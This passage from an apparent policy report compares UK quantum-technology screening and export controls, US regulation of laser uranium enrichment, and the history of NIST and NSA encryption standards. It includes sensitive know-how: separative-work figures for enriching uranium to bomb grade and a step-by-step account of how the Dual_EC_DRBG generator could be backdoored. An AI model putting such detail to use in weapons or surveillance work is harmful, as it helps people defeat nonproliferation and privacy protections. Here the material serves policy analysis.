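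The second order concerned Oxford Nanoscience, which makes dilution refrigerators, the machines that cool many quantum computers to a fraction of a degree above absolute zero. The buyer was also American-owned. The Cabinet Office's *Acquisition of 100% of shareholding in Oxford Nanoscience Limited* (2025) sets out the company's duty to keep the capability in Britain and to continue supplying government projects.

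In both cases ministers were protecting the state's access to a technology, which is a legitimate security aim but differs from preventing harmful use. Neither order restricts what the companies' British customers may do with their products.

The two orders also show that the published sector totals can miss quantum cases. Both fell within the 2025–26 reporting year, yet Baker McKenzie found only one final order under quantum technologies in the annual report. Officials may have put the refrigerators in another sector, because the quantum definition does not cover component suppliers.

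### Shipping the machine abroad

The start-up also needs to find out whether its computer requires an export licence. The UK Government's *Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024* introduced a test that combines the number of qubits with the error rate of the C-NOT gate, a basic operation in which the state of one qubit determines whether another flips.

| Number of qubits | Licence needed if the C-NOT error rate is |
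|---|---|
| 34–99 | 0.01% or lower |
| 100–199 | 0.1% or lower |
| 200–349 | 0.2% or lower |
| 350–499 | 0.3% or lower |
| 500–699 | 0.4% or lower |
| 700–1,099 | 0.5% or lower |
| 1,100–1,999 | 0.6% or lower |
| 2,000 or more | any rate |

Only working qubits that the operator can fully control and that can interact with one another count towards the total. The test does not apply to quantum annealers, which are more specialised machines used mainly for optimisation problems.

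Error rates matter because mistakes accumulate. If each operation fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of completing *g* operations without a mistake is (1 − *p*)^*g*. With an error rate of 0.05%, the start-up's machine would complete 1,000 operations without a mistake about 61% of the time, and it would need a licence. At 0.2%, it would succeed only about 14% of the time and would not need a licence under this test.

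The steps in the table produce some odd results. A 99-qubit machine with an error rate of 0.02% is not controlled, but a 100-qubit machine with an error rate five times as high is. Any list with numerical thresholds will produce cases like this, though engineers can at least tell which machines are controlled. *New Scientist* reported in 2024 that several countries had adopted matching thresholds without publishing the scientific reasoning behind them, so outsiders could not judge whether the numbers were right.

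The controls also cover qubit chips, specially designed control equipment and the more powerful dilution refrigerators, so the start-up may need a licence to export spare parts. The law firm Cooley's *UK Introduces Export Controls for Emerging Technologies* (2024) makes clear that the licence requirement applies to every destination, so sales to close allies are not exempt.

The Export Control Joint Unit, based in the Department for Business and Trade, handles the application. Its officials consult the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence, and assess the risk that the customer will misuse the machine or pass it on.

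Britain introduced these rules nationally because the usual international process was blocked. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* explains that Russia had been vetoing updates to the Wassenaar Arrangement's list, so individual countries began to write their own controls. The EU later gathered many of these controls into a common list. In December 2025, Britain moved its quantum computer entry to a new heading, 4A506, to match the EU rules that apply directly in Northern Ireland. The Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/30* (2025) presents the change as a way to simplify compliance for businesses across the UK.

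### Sharing knowledge with academics

The 2024 rules also cover knowledge, so an engineer at the start-up may need a licence to email unpublished production designs to a colleague in another country. Information already in the public domain and basic scientific research are exempt. Under the Export Control Act 2002, ministers may restrict ordinary scientific communication only when necessary and only as far as necessary.

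A physicist can publish a paper on why qubits lose their information, but probably needs a licence to tell a foreign manufacturer privately how to halve the error rate of a particular chip. Quantum computing has many difficult cases between these two, because university groups often spin out companies while the science is still unsettled.

### Hiring the doctoral student

British and American rules differ most over foreign staff, because Britain has no general equivalent of the American "deemed export" rule. A foreign student can usually work on a machine in a start-up's British laboratory without an export licence, unless the company has reason to think the knowledge will help someone abroad make weapons of mass destruction. Sending the machine's designs to the student's home country may need a licence.

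Britain relies more on checking people before they arrive. The Foreign Office runs the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), under which many foreign postgraduates and researchers need a certificate before they can get a visa to work on sensitive subjects. Applicants describe their planned research, previous studies and funding. Officials assess the risk that the applicant will acquire knowledge useful for weapons of mass destruction or, since 2020, advanced conventional weapons. Citizens of EU countries, the US, Japan and a few other states are exempt.

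The Foreign Office refused 1,104 applicants under the scheme in 2022, up from 13 in 2016, according to figures *The Guardian* obtained in 2023. The figures don't show how many of those people posed a real danger.

ATAS suits universities better than companies. If the student is doing a doctorate at a British university and works part-time for the start-up, officials will have assessed the research planned at the university, which may be quite different from the work at the company. If the start-up sponsors the student as an employee, whether the student needs a certificate depends on the type of job and research. An American student would not need an ATAS certificate in either case.

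After the student arrives, the start-up mostly has to rely on its own judgment. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which is part of MI5, publishes advice called Trusted Research for academics and Secure Innovation for young technology companies. It recommends finding out who is really behind an investor or partner, identifying the most valuable information and limiting who can see it. A separate government team advises universities on risky collaborations. The NPSA's advice is sensible, but the start-up could ignore all of it without breaking the law.

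### Protecting the start-up's own secrets

The start-up has trade secrets that a foreign state might want, and it probably sends them over connections whose encryption a future quantum computer could break. In March 2025 the NCSC published a timetable for moving to post-quantum cryptography, new encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Under the timetable, organisations have until 2028 to find out which of their systems depend on vulnerable encryption and make a plan, until 2031 to move their most important systems, and until 2035 to finish.

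The NCSC aimed this timetable mainly at large organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and companies with custom-built systems. Most small businesses will get the new encryption through ordinary software updates. The start-up may have some custom systems, particularly those that control its computers, but nobody will check whether it has replaced the encryption in them.

Even the first stage may be difficult for some public bodies. In *Government cyber resilience* (2025), the National Audit Office found that departments were using at least 228 outdated computer systems and that the government did not know how vulnerable these were to attack. The auditors did not examine quantum threats, but a department can't plan to replace encryption in systems it doesn't understand. The 2035 date may also seem too late after the weaknesses in current cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced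 in December 2026.

The export rules are meant to slow the spread of powerful quantum computers. The NCSC's timetable complements them because it is intended to reduce how much depends on the rules working.

### What none of the programmes examines

If the start-up developed a quantum sensor that could detect objects behind a wall or under the ground, and sold it to a private security firm in Manchester, the sale would involve no shares, exports or visas, and the NCSC's timetable would not apply. No official would have to consider whether the firm might use the sensor to map the tunnels under a military base, or sell it to someone who would.

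Ministers might still be able, in principle, to call in a business's purchase of a single machine. CMS explains that the 2021 Act covers assets, including physical property, as well as companies. But the duty to notify applies only to deals in shares or votes, so officials would have to hear about the sale some other way, and they are unlikely to be watching for sales of individual sensors.

The data protection regulator could act if the security firm recorded identifiable people without a lawful reason. That would protect the people behind the wall, but it would not settle whether the sensor should be on general sale, a security question that the council had left to others.

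Renting out a quantum computer raises a similar problem. Many customers use these machines over the internet, and a foreign customer could run a calculation on the start-up's computer without the machine or its designs leaving Britain. Export controls cover transfers of equipment, software and technical knowledge, so renting out computing time probably falls outside them. The start-up would then need a licence to ship the machine to a foreign customer but not to let that customer use it remotely.

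Timing creates another gap. An investor who buys 26% of a company while it does only fundamental research has no duty to notify. If the company starts building products a year later, the investor already holds the shares, so there is no new purchase to notify. Ministers can call in a deal for up to five years after completion, but only if they become aware of it.

The hardest risk to detect may be a combination of steps that look harmless separately. The start-up's investor, customer and student might all have links to the same foreign laboratory. The Cabinet Office would assess the investor, the Export Control Joint Unit would assess the customer, and the Foreign Office would assess the student. These officials can share information, and perhaps routinely do, but the programmes' rules do not make any of them publicly responsible for the company as a whole.

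Ministers have proposed a new power that would affect some domestic sales. Martin (2026) reported in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, published in August, would let a senior minister order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a particular supplier or to remove its equipment. The sectors include energy, water, transport, health and data centres. The power is meant for cases where the supplier is the danger, so it would not obviously help where a trustworthy British company sells a sensor to a dangerous customer.

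### Complaints about burden and predictability

Most published criticism of investment screening comes from businesses and their lawyers, who think it covers too much. The Cabinet Office's own review, the *Report on the National Security and Investment Act 2021*, concluded that the notification rules had largely identified high-risk activities without disproportionately burdening businesses. It also found some room for improvement, and ministers consulted on changes between July and October 2025.

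The government published its conclusions in March 2026 in the Cabinet Office's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026). It plans to stop requiring notification from companies that merely use AI, add water companies, and create separate sectors for semiconductors and critical minerals. It proposed no change to the definition of quantum technology. The new semiconductor sector will probably still affect some quantum companies because, according to CMS, the draft included chips with a specific use in quantum applications.

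These changes are modest. In its 2025 consultation document of the same name, the Cabinet Office estimated that they would lead to between 10 fewer and 35 more mandatory notifications a year. The consultation drew 41 responses. Law firms sent 39% of those that came through the online portal, and universities and other higher education institutions sent 8%, so ministers heard much more from people who advise on deals than from people who might understand the capabilities of a new sensor.

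In a letter to a parliamentary committee, quoted by the website Beyond the Vote (2026), Darren Jones, then the minister in charge of screening, acknowledged that many of those consulted still found some definitions too broad or too technical. He said he remained committed to minimising the impact on businesses. In *National Security and Investment Regime (NSI) Reforms*, the law firm Irwin Mitchell welcomed the narrower approach to AI but was disappointed that in some areas the government planned to change only its guidance and not the legal wording, which businesses have to obey.

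Clearer definitions would not make the outcome of a review much easier to predict. In *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a September 2026 commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, Dan Spacie found that the share of reviewed notifications that officials called in had stayed between 4.4% and 4.5% for three years. He argued that the uncertainty was about which capabilities ministers would decide Britain had to control. The Oxford Nanoscience order supports his argument, because a company selling refrigerators might not have expected to become a national security case. When he wrote, the changes to the listed sectors still required secondary legislation.

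### Who can check the decisions

Ministers must by law report to Parliament on investment screening every year, and they publish a notice of each final order. The notices are short, and they set out what the companies have to do without explaining what ministers feared would happen otherwise. In the Oxford Ionics case, the Cabinet Office described the risk in a single line, as relating to the company's "leading role in developing cutting edge quantum computing capabilities".

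While the 2021 Act was going through Parliament, the House of Lords voted to give the Intelligence and Security Committee a formal role in scrutinising the new system. The government persuaded the House of Commons to reject this, and ministers said that the select committee responsible for business could scrutinise it, with confidential briefings where necessary. The Intelligence and Security Committee disagreed, and repeated its objections in its 2023 report on China.

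The intelligence committee had the better argument, at least for quantum technology. A business committee is well placed to judge whether screening takes too long or deters investors. But its members would need regular access to intelligence to judge whether officials have missed a dangerous deal, and the intelligence committee exists to receive that intelligence.

The proposed power over suppliers would leave outsiders with even less to examine. Martin reported that ministers would have to publish a notice of the order that named the company receiving it. They would not have to name the supplier or send it a copy, and they could forbid the company from discussing the order.

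## Uranium enrichment licences and the question of weapons proliferation

Governments have had far longer to work out how to oversee uranium enrichment than quantum computing. The United States built its first enrichment plants to make a bomb. The Regulatory Horizons Council left security out, but the US civilian regulator cannot, because Congress requires it to consider "the common defense and security" before it licenses a plant.

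In 2010 a society of physicists asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to require every company seeking a uranium enrichment licence to assess whether its plant might contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. The NRC refused, partly because it believed that other parts of the government could judge this better than a company could.

### From reactor fuel to bomb material

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, forms of the element whose atoms differ slightly in weight. The lighter one, uranium-235, can sustain the chain reaction that drives both reactors and bombs, but makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium. Enrichment raises that share by removing the heavier uranium-238. Most reactors run on fuel with 3–5% uranium-235, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026). Bomb designers prefer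 uranium enriched to about 90%.

Today's commercial plants use gas centrifuges, which spin uranium in gas form very fast to push the heavier molecules towards the wall. Each centrifuge enriches the uranium only slightly, so a plant passes the gas through long chains of them. In laser enrichment, operators tune a laser to a wavelength that mainly excites molecules containing one isotope. The excited molecules behave differently from the rest, so operators can separate them.

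Making reactor fuel takes most of the separation work needed to make bomb material. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. A plant that lost none of those seven would have to remove 825 of the heavier atoms to reach the 4% used in reactor fuel, leaving seven in 175. It would need to remove only about 167 more to reach the 90% used in bombs.

Real plants lose some uranium-235 in their waste, so engineers measure effort in separative work units. They give each kilogram of uranium a value that depends on *x*, the fraction of it that is uranium-235:

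V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

The work needed to enrich uranium is the separative value of everything that comes out of the plant, including waste, minus the separative value of what went in. If the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235 and the plant reuses leftovers from the later stages, producing a kilogram of 90% enriched uranium takes about 193 separative work units. About 78% of that work goes into reaching 5%, and about 84% into reaching 8%, the limit for the newest American plant.

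### How American law divides the work

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and later laws spread responsibility for enrichment across several agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects commercial plants. Before it issues a licence, it must find that doing so would not be "inimical to the common defense and security" or to public health and safety. It also licenses exports of nuclear material and specialised nuclear equipment.

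The Department of Energy makes the country's nuclear weapons, and its specialists have helped test AI models for dangerous nuclear knowledge. A company that wants to share nuclear know-how with a foreign partner, rather than sell it equipment, generally needs the department's approval. The Commerce Department handles exports of goods that have both nuclear and non-nuclear uses.

The State Department negotiates the agreements that other countries need for significant nuclear trade with the US. For each agreement it must write a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement, with technical help from the NRC and others. The statement covers whether the safeguards are adequate and whether the other country might use American help for military purposes. Congress requires the statement to be unclassified, with secret material in a classified annex.

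A category of secret called Restricted Data connects all these bodies. It covers information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of plutonium or enriched uranium, and the use of these materials to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Unlike other classified information, it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, without any official's decision, even if that person has never worked for the government. Anyone in the US who invents a new way to enrich uranium must report it to the Department of Energy or apply for a patent. The department then tells the inventor which parts to protect.

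SILEX, the laser process at the centre of the American dispute, passed through most of this system. The Australian company Silex Systems developed it, and the State Department negotiated an agreement, for which the assessment dates from 1999, that allowed Australia and the United States to share it. Global Laser Enrichment (GLE), a company then controlled by General Electric and Hitachi, later applied to the NRC for permission to build a plant in Wilmington, North Carolina.

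### What the physicists asked for

The American Physical Society (APS), the main professional body for American physicists, filed its petition in November 2010, while the NRC was considering GLE's application. The society wanted to add a sentence to the licensing rules that would have required every applicant for a licence to enrich uranium, or to reprocess spent fuel and recover its plutonium, to include "an assessment of the proliferation risks" that building and running the plant might pose. The APS left the NRC to decide how those risks should be assessed.

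As the NRC's *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013) records, the society accepted that applications already contained relevant information. Its complaint was that this information lay scattered through the application and nobody put it together. It suggested three questions that could go unanswered as a result:

- Could someone easily alter the design to divert nuclear material?
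- Could someone build and run such a plant without detection?
- Does the technology need unusual parts, so that governments could spot a secret plant by tracking who buys them?

The second question mattered most for lasers. Earlier in 2010, an APS study group had warned that some new technologies, such as laser enrichment, could be "game changers" because they would allow smaller, more efficient plants that are harder to find. The society added that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had set up a division to improve its detection of secret plants, and that the Department of Energy was paying for research specifically on detecting laser enrichment.

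Supporters also feared that commercial success would encourage imitation. A country might hesitate to spend years on an unproven process but copy one that an American company had shown to work. One commenter pointed out that the process would not need to be profitable, since an inefficient pilot plant could still make enough material for a weapon.

The NRC received 2,389 responses to the petition. Most were identical emails in support, so the total is little indication of the argument's strength. But 50 separate letters, some from members of Congress, backed the petition, and only two opposed it. Members of the House of Representatives had already written to the NRC about A. Q. Khan, who took centrifuge designs from the European enrichment company URENCO and later ran a network that sold the technology abroad. One of the two opponents thought Khan was a poor example, arguing that American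 intelligence had known what he was doing and that he had been allowed to continue for political reasons.

### The NRC's two reasons

The NRC licensed the Wilmington plant on 25 September 2012, almost two years after receiving the petition and before answering it. It published its refusal of the petition in June 2013.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) first reason was that its licensing process already dealt with proliferation. An enrichment company must guard its plant, account for its uranium, vet its staff, protect secret technology and be able to detect unauthorised production. NRC inspectors check the security arrangements every year, and the Department of Energy certifies the plants' classified computer networks on the NRC's behalf. Every applicant had also proposed a limit of 10% enrichment or less. The NRC conceded that a company could in theory change its equipment to enrich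 uranium beyond its limit, but expected inspectors to catch this.

These are serious protections against theft and cheating by the operator, but they don't address the risk that a foreign government will see an American plant succeed and start its own laser programme. The NRC replied that its security rules would keep the design details from such a government. It also said that whether a licence might show that a technology is feasible "is not a consideration in the NRC licensing process".

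The NRC's second reason was that the federal government can assess proliferation risks better than an applicant can. A company has no intelligence service, so it cannot know which countries are trying to acquire laser technology or how close they are to getting it. The NRC said that this assessment belonged to the State Department, the Department of Energy and other agencies, which kept the NRC informed. It also said that a hearing on one plant was the wrong place to settle national policy.

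The NRC knew of no enrichment technology too small or too efficient to detect. It noted that the Wilmington plant would have a main building of about 600,000 square feet, with sections 160 feet high, on a site of nearly 100 acres. The plant would use about as much energy as a comparable centrifuge plant and be only a third to a half smaller. The NRC also expected it to give off traces that would identify it.

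These figures are for large commercial plants, but the physicists were worried about small secret ones. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. Producing that takes about 5,400 separative work units, on the assumptions used above, while a large commercial plant may produce several million units a year. Floor space doesn't shrink in exact proportion to output, but a plant that made material for one bomb a year could clearly be far smaller than the one in North Carolina. If a laser plant is a third to a half smaller than a centrifuge plant, that gives some support to the APS's concern.

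According to the Arms Control Association's *NRC Nixes Bid for Proliferation Reviews*, the APS called the NRC's refusal to require these reviews "unfortunate". It urged companies to assess the risks voluntarily, because someone could secretly use such enrichment technologies to build small plants that are hard to detect.

A country that wants a bomb can already use centrifuges, which many engineers understand and which also fit into small buildings. Lasers would make proliferation worse only if they were easier to hide, buy or operate than centrifuges, and the size of a secret plant is not enough to show that they are. Outsiders can't judge this well because the relevant details are Restricted Data.

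### Who assesses the effect abroad?

The NRC's second reason is a strong objection to the sentence the APS proposed, but a weaker one to the general idea, because the government could write the assessment itself. The applicant could still help with the engineering, since it probably knows better than an intelligence agency which parts of its machine are hard to obtain.

In 1999 the Department of Energy assessed how a plan to treat American spent fuel at an American site would affect proliferation, considering three technical factors and four policy ones. Commenters cited this assessment and asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to make a similar one. The NRC replied that its existing rules were adequate.

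For laser enrichment, the NRC relied on the State Department's assessment of the agreement with Australia to argue that the government had considered the risks of SILEX before GLE applied for a licence. But that assessment was 13 years old when the NRC licensed the Wilmington plant. By law, the assessment had to examine the terms of cooperation with Australia, a close ally, but it did not have to consider whether a commercial plant in North Carolina would encourage a third country to copy the process. Elsewhere in its refusal, the NRC wrote that the statement required for such an agreement "does not address the domestic licensing actions of the NRC".

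If an American had invented the process, there would be even less to rely on, because there would be no international agreement for the State Department to assess. For that case, the NRC pointed to the duty to report inventions to the Department of Energy. It was "confident" that the government would have assessed the proliferation risks before any licence application. But the procedure it described leads only to a decision about which information to keep secret. Officials could complete it without considering whether building the plant was a good idea.

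GLE had commissioned its own proliferation assessment. The APS said the assessment had not exposed any secrets, delayed the project or added much to its cost. The company did not submit it with its application, and the NRC did not consider it.

The NRC named the departments responsible for proliferation policy, but it did not identify a law that requires any of them to assess how a particular American enrichment plant would affect proliferation abroad. Nor did it cite a published assessment of this kind for laser enrichment. The State Department and the intelligence agencies may well have studied the question in secret. If they did, the public cannot know what they concluded or whether the NRC's commissioners read their findings.

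Presidents have sometimes made this kind of judgment. In the 1970s Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter held back commercial reprocessing in the US, partly because of the example it would set for other countries. When two commenters cited this precedent, the NRC answered that such decisions belong to the president and Congress. That is a reasonable view of a regulator's role, but it assumes that someone will bring the question to the president before the regulator issues a licence.

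### The order for periodic reviews

The five commissioners approved the refusal in May 2013. In *Staff Requirements* (2013), Bavol, the NRC's acting secretary, passed on their instruction that staff "periodically review" the rules to make sure they could meet new proliferation challenges from enrichment or reprocessing technologies "the NRC has not previously licensed".

The order set no timetable for these reviews and did not require staff to publish them. Read literally, the order may not have covered laser enrichment, the subject that prompted the petition, because the NRC had licensed a laser plant eight months earlier.

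The commissioners also wanted staff to explain to the public the NRC's role in preventing proliferation. They noted that the agency's rules and guidance rarely mentioned "proliferation" and did not define it. This is a problem for the NRC's first reason. Without a definition, an agency can still prevent theft, but it will struggle to show that it has weighed the risk of proliferation as a whole.

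The commissioners made one concession to the APS. They asked staff to write down considerations that future applicants could use when designing their plants, and suggested that companies might do well to consider the society's questions about design and detection. They did not think the NRC needed to review the answers.

Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC, said the system was not "broken or deficient" and that other agencies were "on the frontlines" of preventing proliferation. But the Arms Control Association reported that she wanted "a more comprehensive strategy" for assessing the risks of technologies that companies asked the NRC to license. The APS had asked for something similar, though it wanted the applicant to write the first draft.

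### From Wilmington to Paducah

The Wilmington plant was never built, so the fear that a commercial laser plant would lead others to copy it remained untested. The NRC terminated the plant's licence in January 2021, although GLE still runs a test system in the town under another company's licence.

GLE then turned to Paducah, Kentucky, the site of an old government enrichment plant. Silex Systems now owns 51% of GLE, and the Canadian uranium producer Cameco owns 49%. GLE completed its application in June 2025, and the NRC accepted it for review on 4 August. The company wants to process depleted uranium, the waste from earlier enrichment, which still contains some uranium-235. It can raise the uranium-235 content back to the natural level or enrich uranium further, to a maximum of 8%.

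The NRC issued the licence on 30 November 2026, after a 16-month review. World Nuclear News reported that this was two months ahead of schedule and twice as fast as the NRC's earlier reviews of commercial enrichment plants. The licence allows GLE to perform up to 6 million separative work units a year, more than 1,000 times the amount needed to make one bomb's worth of uranium from natural uranium.

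An 8% limit is higher than the 5% that has been usual for reactor fuel, but it is within the 10% limit that the NRC mentioned in 2013 and well below the 20% at which uranium counts as highly enriched. A country that copied the plant and stockpiled 8% uranium would have slightly less work left to make a bomb than with 5% uranium. That difference seems less important than whether the country could copy the laser process at all.

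### Secret documents and a cancelled hearing

Parts of GLE's application are classified, some of them as Restricted Data. The NRC's *Global Laser Enrichment, LLC; (Paducah Laser Enrichment Facility)* (2026), an order of 4 March, set out the rules for access. Anyone who wanted to see the classified parts, including opponents' lawyers and expert witnesses, needed a security clearance. The main guide to what is secret about the process is also secret. The licensing judges could not reconsider officials' decisions about what to classify.

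The same order provided for two kinds of hearing. People the licence might affect could ask for a contested hearing to argue against it. Whether or not anyone did, three judges from the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board would hold an uncontested hearing to check that the NRC's staff had done an adequate review.

Two opponents came forward in May: the Kentucky Resources Council, an environmental law group, and Michael McVicker, a Paducah resident. In July the judges rejected both requests. According to WKMS's *Ky. environmental group appealing petition to halt Global Laser Enrichment licensing process* (2026), the judges ruled that neither opponent had standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake in the outcome. The council appealed.

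The judges then began to prepare for the uncontested hearing. In the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Request to Commission* (2026), dated 13 July, they asked for a classification adviser to help them discuss the laser process "as openly and transparently as practicable" without revealing secrets. The request was sensible, and the hearing might have produced the fullest public account of the technology by people who had seen the classified documents.

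In the NRC's *Order* (2026) of 26 August, the commissioners cancelled the uncontested hearing on their own initiative, to match the procedure they had chosen for a centrifuge plant in Tennessee. Instead, they reopened the contested case and counted it as the hearing that the law requires. By then the judges had turned away both opponents, and the council's appeal was still pending.

Proliferation seems to have played little part in the challenges to the Paducah plant. *Update on Paducah Enrichment* (2026), by the nuclear watchdog group TMIA, describes the objections as mostly environmental. They included earthquake risk, the combined effects of neighbouring plants and the NRC's use of a general environmental study written for reactors. The council also questioned whether the Department of Energy could legally sell GLE the depleted uranium.

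Outside the hearings, CounterPunch's *Secrets and Shortcuts* (2026), an opinion article against the plant, warned that the same basic process and equipment can make both reactor fuel and bomb material. But its writer did not list proliferation as one of the two main issues when summarising the case for TMIA two months later. This may be a practical choice, because an opponent who reads the 2013 refusal will conclude that the NRC is unlikely to hear an argument about what other countries might do.

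The NRC's leaders have been more willing to discuss national security as a reason to build the plant. When the NRC issued the licence, its chairman, Ho Nieh, said that strengthening the American fuel cycle was "essential to our national security". In 2011, a commenter had accused the NRC of a double standard in its environmental reviews, saying that it included security arguments for a licence but excluded those against. The NRC did not answer the accusation in 2013 because it considered environmental law outside the scope of the petition.

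GLE has not yet made a final decision to invest in the plant, and *NRC Licenses First New Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Nearly 15 Years* (Mercer, 2026) gives 2030 as the target for commercial production. The State Department and the Department of Energy therefore still have time to publish an unclassified assessment, with a secret annex, before anyone shows that the process works on a commercial scale.

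## Cryptography standards and the discoveries of 2026

Nearly everyone relies on encryption, while only a few companies enrich uranium. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Paoletto lists bank logins, private calls, Wi-Fi networks, cars and city power grids among the things encryption protects. A weakness in a common encryption method therefore matters to civilians at least as much as to soldiers and spies.

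In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Security Agency (NSA) share the job of setting encryption standards, but the NSA also tries to read other countries' messages. When AI companies found weaknesses in encryption in use today, the public heard about them mainly from the NSA.

### What an encryption standard does

An encryption standard is a published method for scrambling data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It specifies the mathematical steps and the length of the key, so that one company's browser can exchange data with another company's server. Other standards cover digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or released a piece of software, and the random numbers computers use to make keys. Federal agencies have to follow NIST's standards. Few suppliers want to build a separate product for the government, so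 banks and phones around the world use the same methods.

The NSA has conflicting interests in cryptography standards. It wants strong standards because American agencies, companies and soldiers depend on them. But its codebreakers would benefit from weak ones, because foreign targets buy the same products. An agency with both jobs would prefer a method that only it can break, though others might also discover how to break it.

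Both interests shaped the Data Encryption Standard of 1977, which IBM designed. According to a declassified NSA history, the agency helped IBM strengthen the design against mathematical attacks but also pressed for a shorter key. IBM had planned 64 bits and the NSA wanted 48, and they settled on 56. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys, and a 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values, too many for most people to search in 1977. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours.

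### How Congress divided NIST from the NSA

In 1984 President Reagan gave the NSA a leading role in protecting government computers, including those that held "sensitive but unclassified" information. Many in Congress objected to a military intelligence agency supervising civilian data, and Congress responded with the Computer Security Act of 1987. The Act made the National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST the next year, responsible for standards for federal systems other than national security systems. It also required the bureau to draw on the NSA's technical advice where appropriate.

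NIST had to consult the NSA to some extent, because the NSA employed far more cryptographers. But in 1989 the two agencies went further and set up a working group, with three members from each, to review security techniques before the public saw them. Critics complained that this gave the NSA a veto. In 1993 Congress's auditors reported that NIST followed the NSA's lead on some cryptographic standards.

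Later laws replaced the 1987 Act but kept the division, and NIST must still consult the NSA. As the civilian regulator, NIST has its own legal authority, publishes its standards and invites comments on them, but it relies on the NSA for some of its expertise, and the NSA may want a different result.

### The random number generator

The most serious known failure of this arrangement involved a standard for generating random numbers. Encryption keys are generated from random numbers, so an attacker who can predict them can work out the keys without breaking the encryption itself.

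In 2006 NIST published a standard with four approved random number generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a fixed rule for adding them. Adding *s* copies of a point *P* gives another point, *sP*. A computer can find *sP* from *s* quickly, but finding *s* from *sP* is meant to be infeasible.

The standard supplied two points, *P* and *Q*. The generator holds a secret number *s*, and in each round it does two things:

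- it outputs most of the *x*-coordinate of *sQ*, leaving out 16 bits;
- it replaces *s* with the *x*-coordinate of *sP*, ready for the next round.

Suppose that whoever chose the points kept a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. After seeing one output, that person can try all 65,536 possible values of the missing 16 bits to get a short list of candidates for the point *sQ*. Multiplying the right candidate by *d* gives *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, and the *x*-coordinate of *sP* is the generator's next secret number. The attacker can use a little more output to confirm which candidate was right, and can then predict everything the generator produces, including other people's keys.

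Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft described this possibility at a conference in August 2007. They did not accuse the NSA of keeping *d*, and nobody has publicly proved that it did, but the NSA never showed how it had chosen the points. According to emails that came out later, NIST's John Kelsey had asked in 2004 where *Q* came from. An engineer working on the standard replied that the NSA had rejected the idea of generating *Q* openly and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly.

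NIST left the generator in the standard for six more years. It was much slower than the other three, so few engineers would have chosen it on merit, but the security company RSA made it the default in a widely used software kit. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract to do so. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products.

In September 2013 *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and ProPublica reported on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described a programme that cost about $250 million a year and worked partly by influencing commercial standards, and the *Times* connected it to Dual_EC_DRBG. Within days NIST advised people to stop using the generator. NIST dropped it from a draft of the revised standard in April 2014 and from the final version in 2015. That year Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's research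 director, called the agency's failure to withdraw its support after 2007 "regrettable".

One agency can exploit a weakness built for another. In December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Juniper had used Dual_EC_DRBG with its own value of *Q*, and researchers found that intruders had replaced that value in 2012. An intruder who knew the *d* that matched the new value could read traffic that Juniper's customers thought was private.

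NIST asked its outside advisory committee to review what had gone wrong. The committee consulted seven experts, including the cryptographer Ron Rivest and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, and reported in July 2014. It advised NIST to hire more cryptographers, work more closely with academics and keep better public records of its decisions. It said NIST could still consult the NSA, but needed enough expertise to judge the agency's advice and reject it when necessary. The committee also wanted NIST to review its legal duty to work with the NSA and seek changes if that duty hindered the development of good standards.

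These recommendations were sensible because they addressed NIST's dependence on the NSA as well as the secrecy. NIST had published the Dual_EC standard, and outsiders had found the problem within about a year. But NIST lacked the confidence, or perhaps the staff, to act on a public warning that contradicted the NSA.

### Encryption as a munition

The US government also tried to limit the spread of strong encryption through export controls. Until 1996 the State Department regulated most encryption as a munition. In practice, companies could easily export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were limited to about 40 bits. The machine that took 56 hours to find a 56-bit key could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

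Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him in 1992 that he needed a licence. He sued in 1995 with the Electronic Frontier Foundation's help, arguing that source code is speech and that the government was censoring him before he could publish. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel agreed that source code counts as speech under the First Amendment, and in December of that year she ruled the licensing scheme unconstitutional.

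A month before that second ruling, President Clinton had ordered the transfer of commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's dual-use list. This put a civilian department in charge, but Commerce still consulted the Defense Department, and the Justice Department gained a formal say. The rules remained strict, and in one respect absurd, since they covered source code on a disk but not the same code in a printed book. Volunteers in Europe scanned an entire encryption program from books that its American publisher had exported legally.

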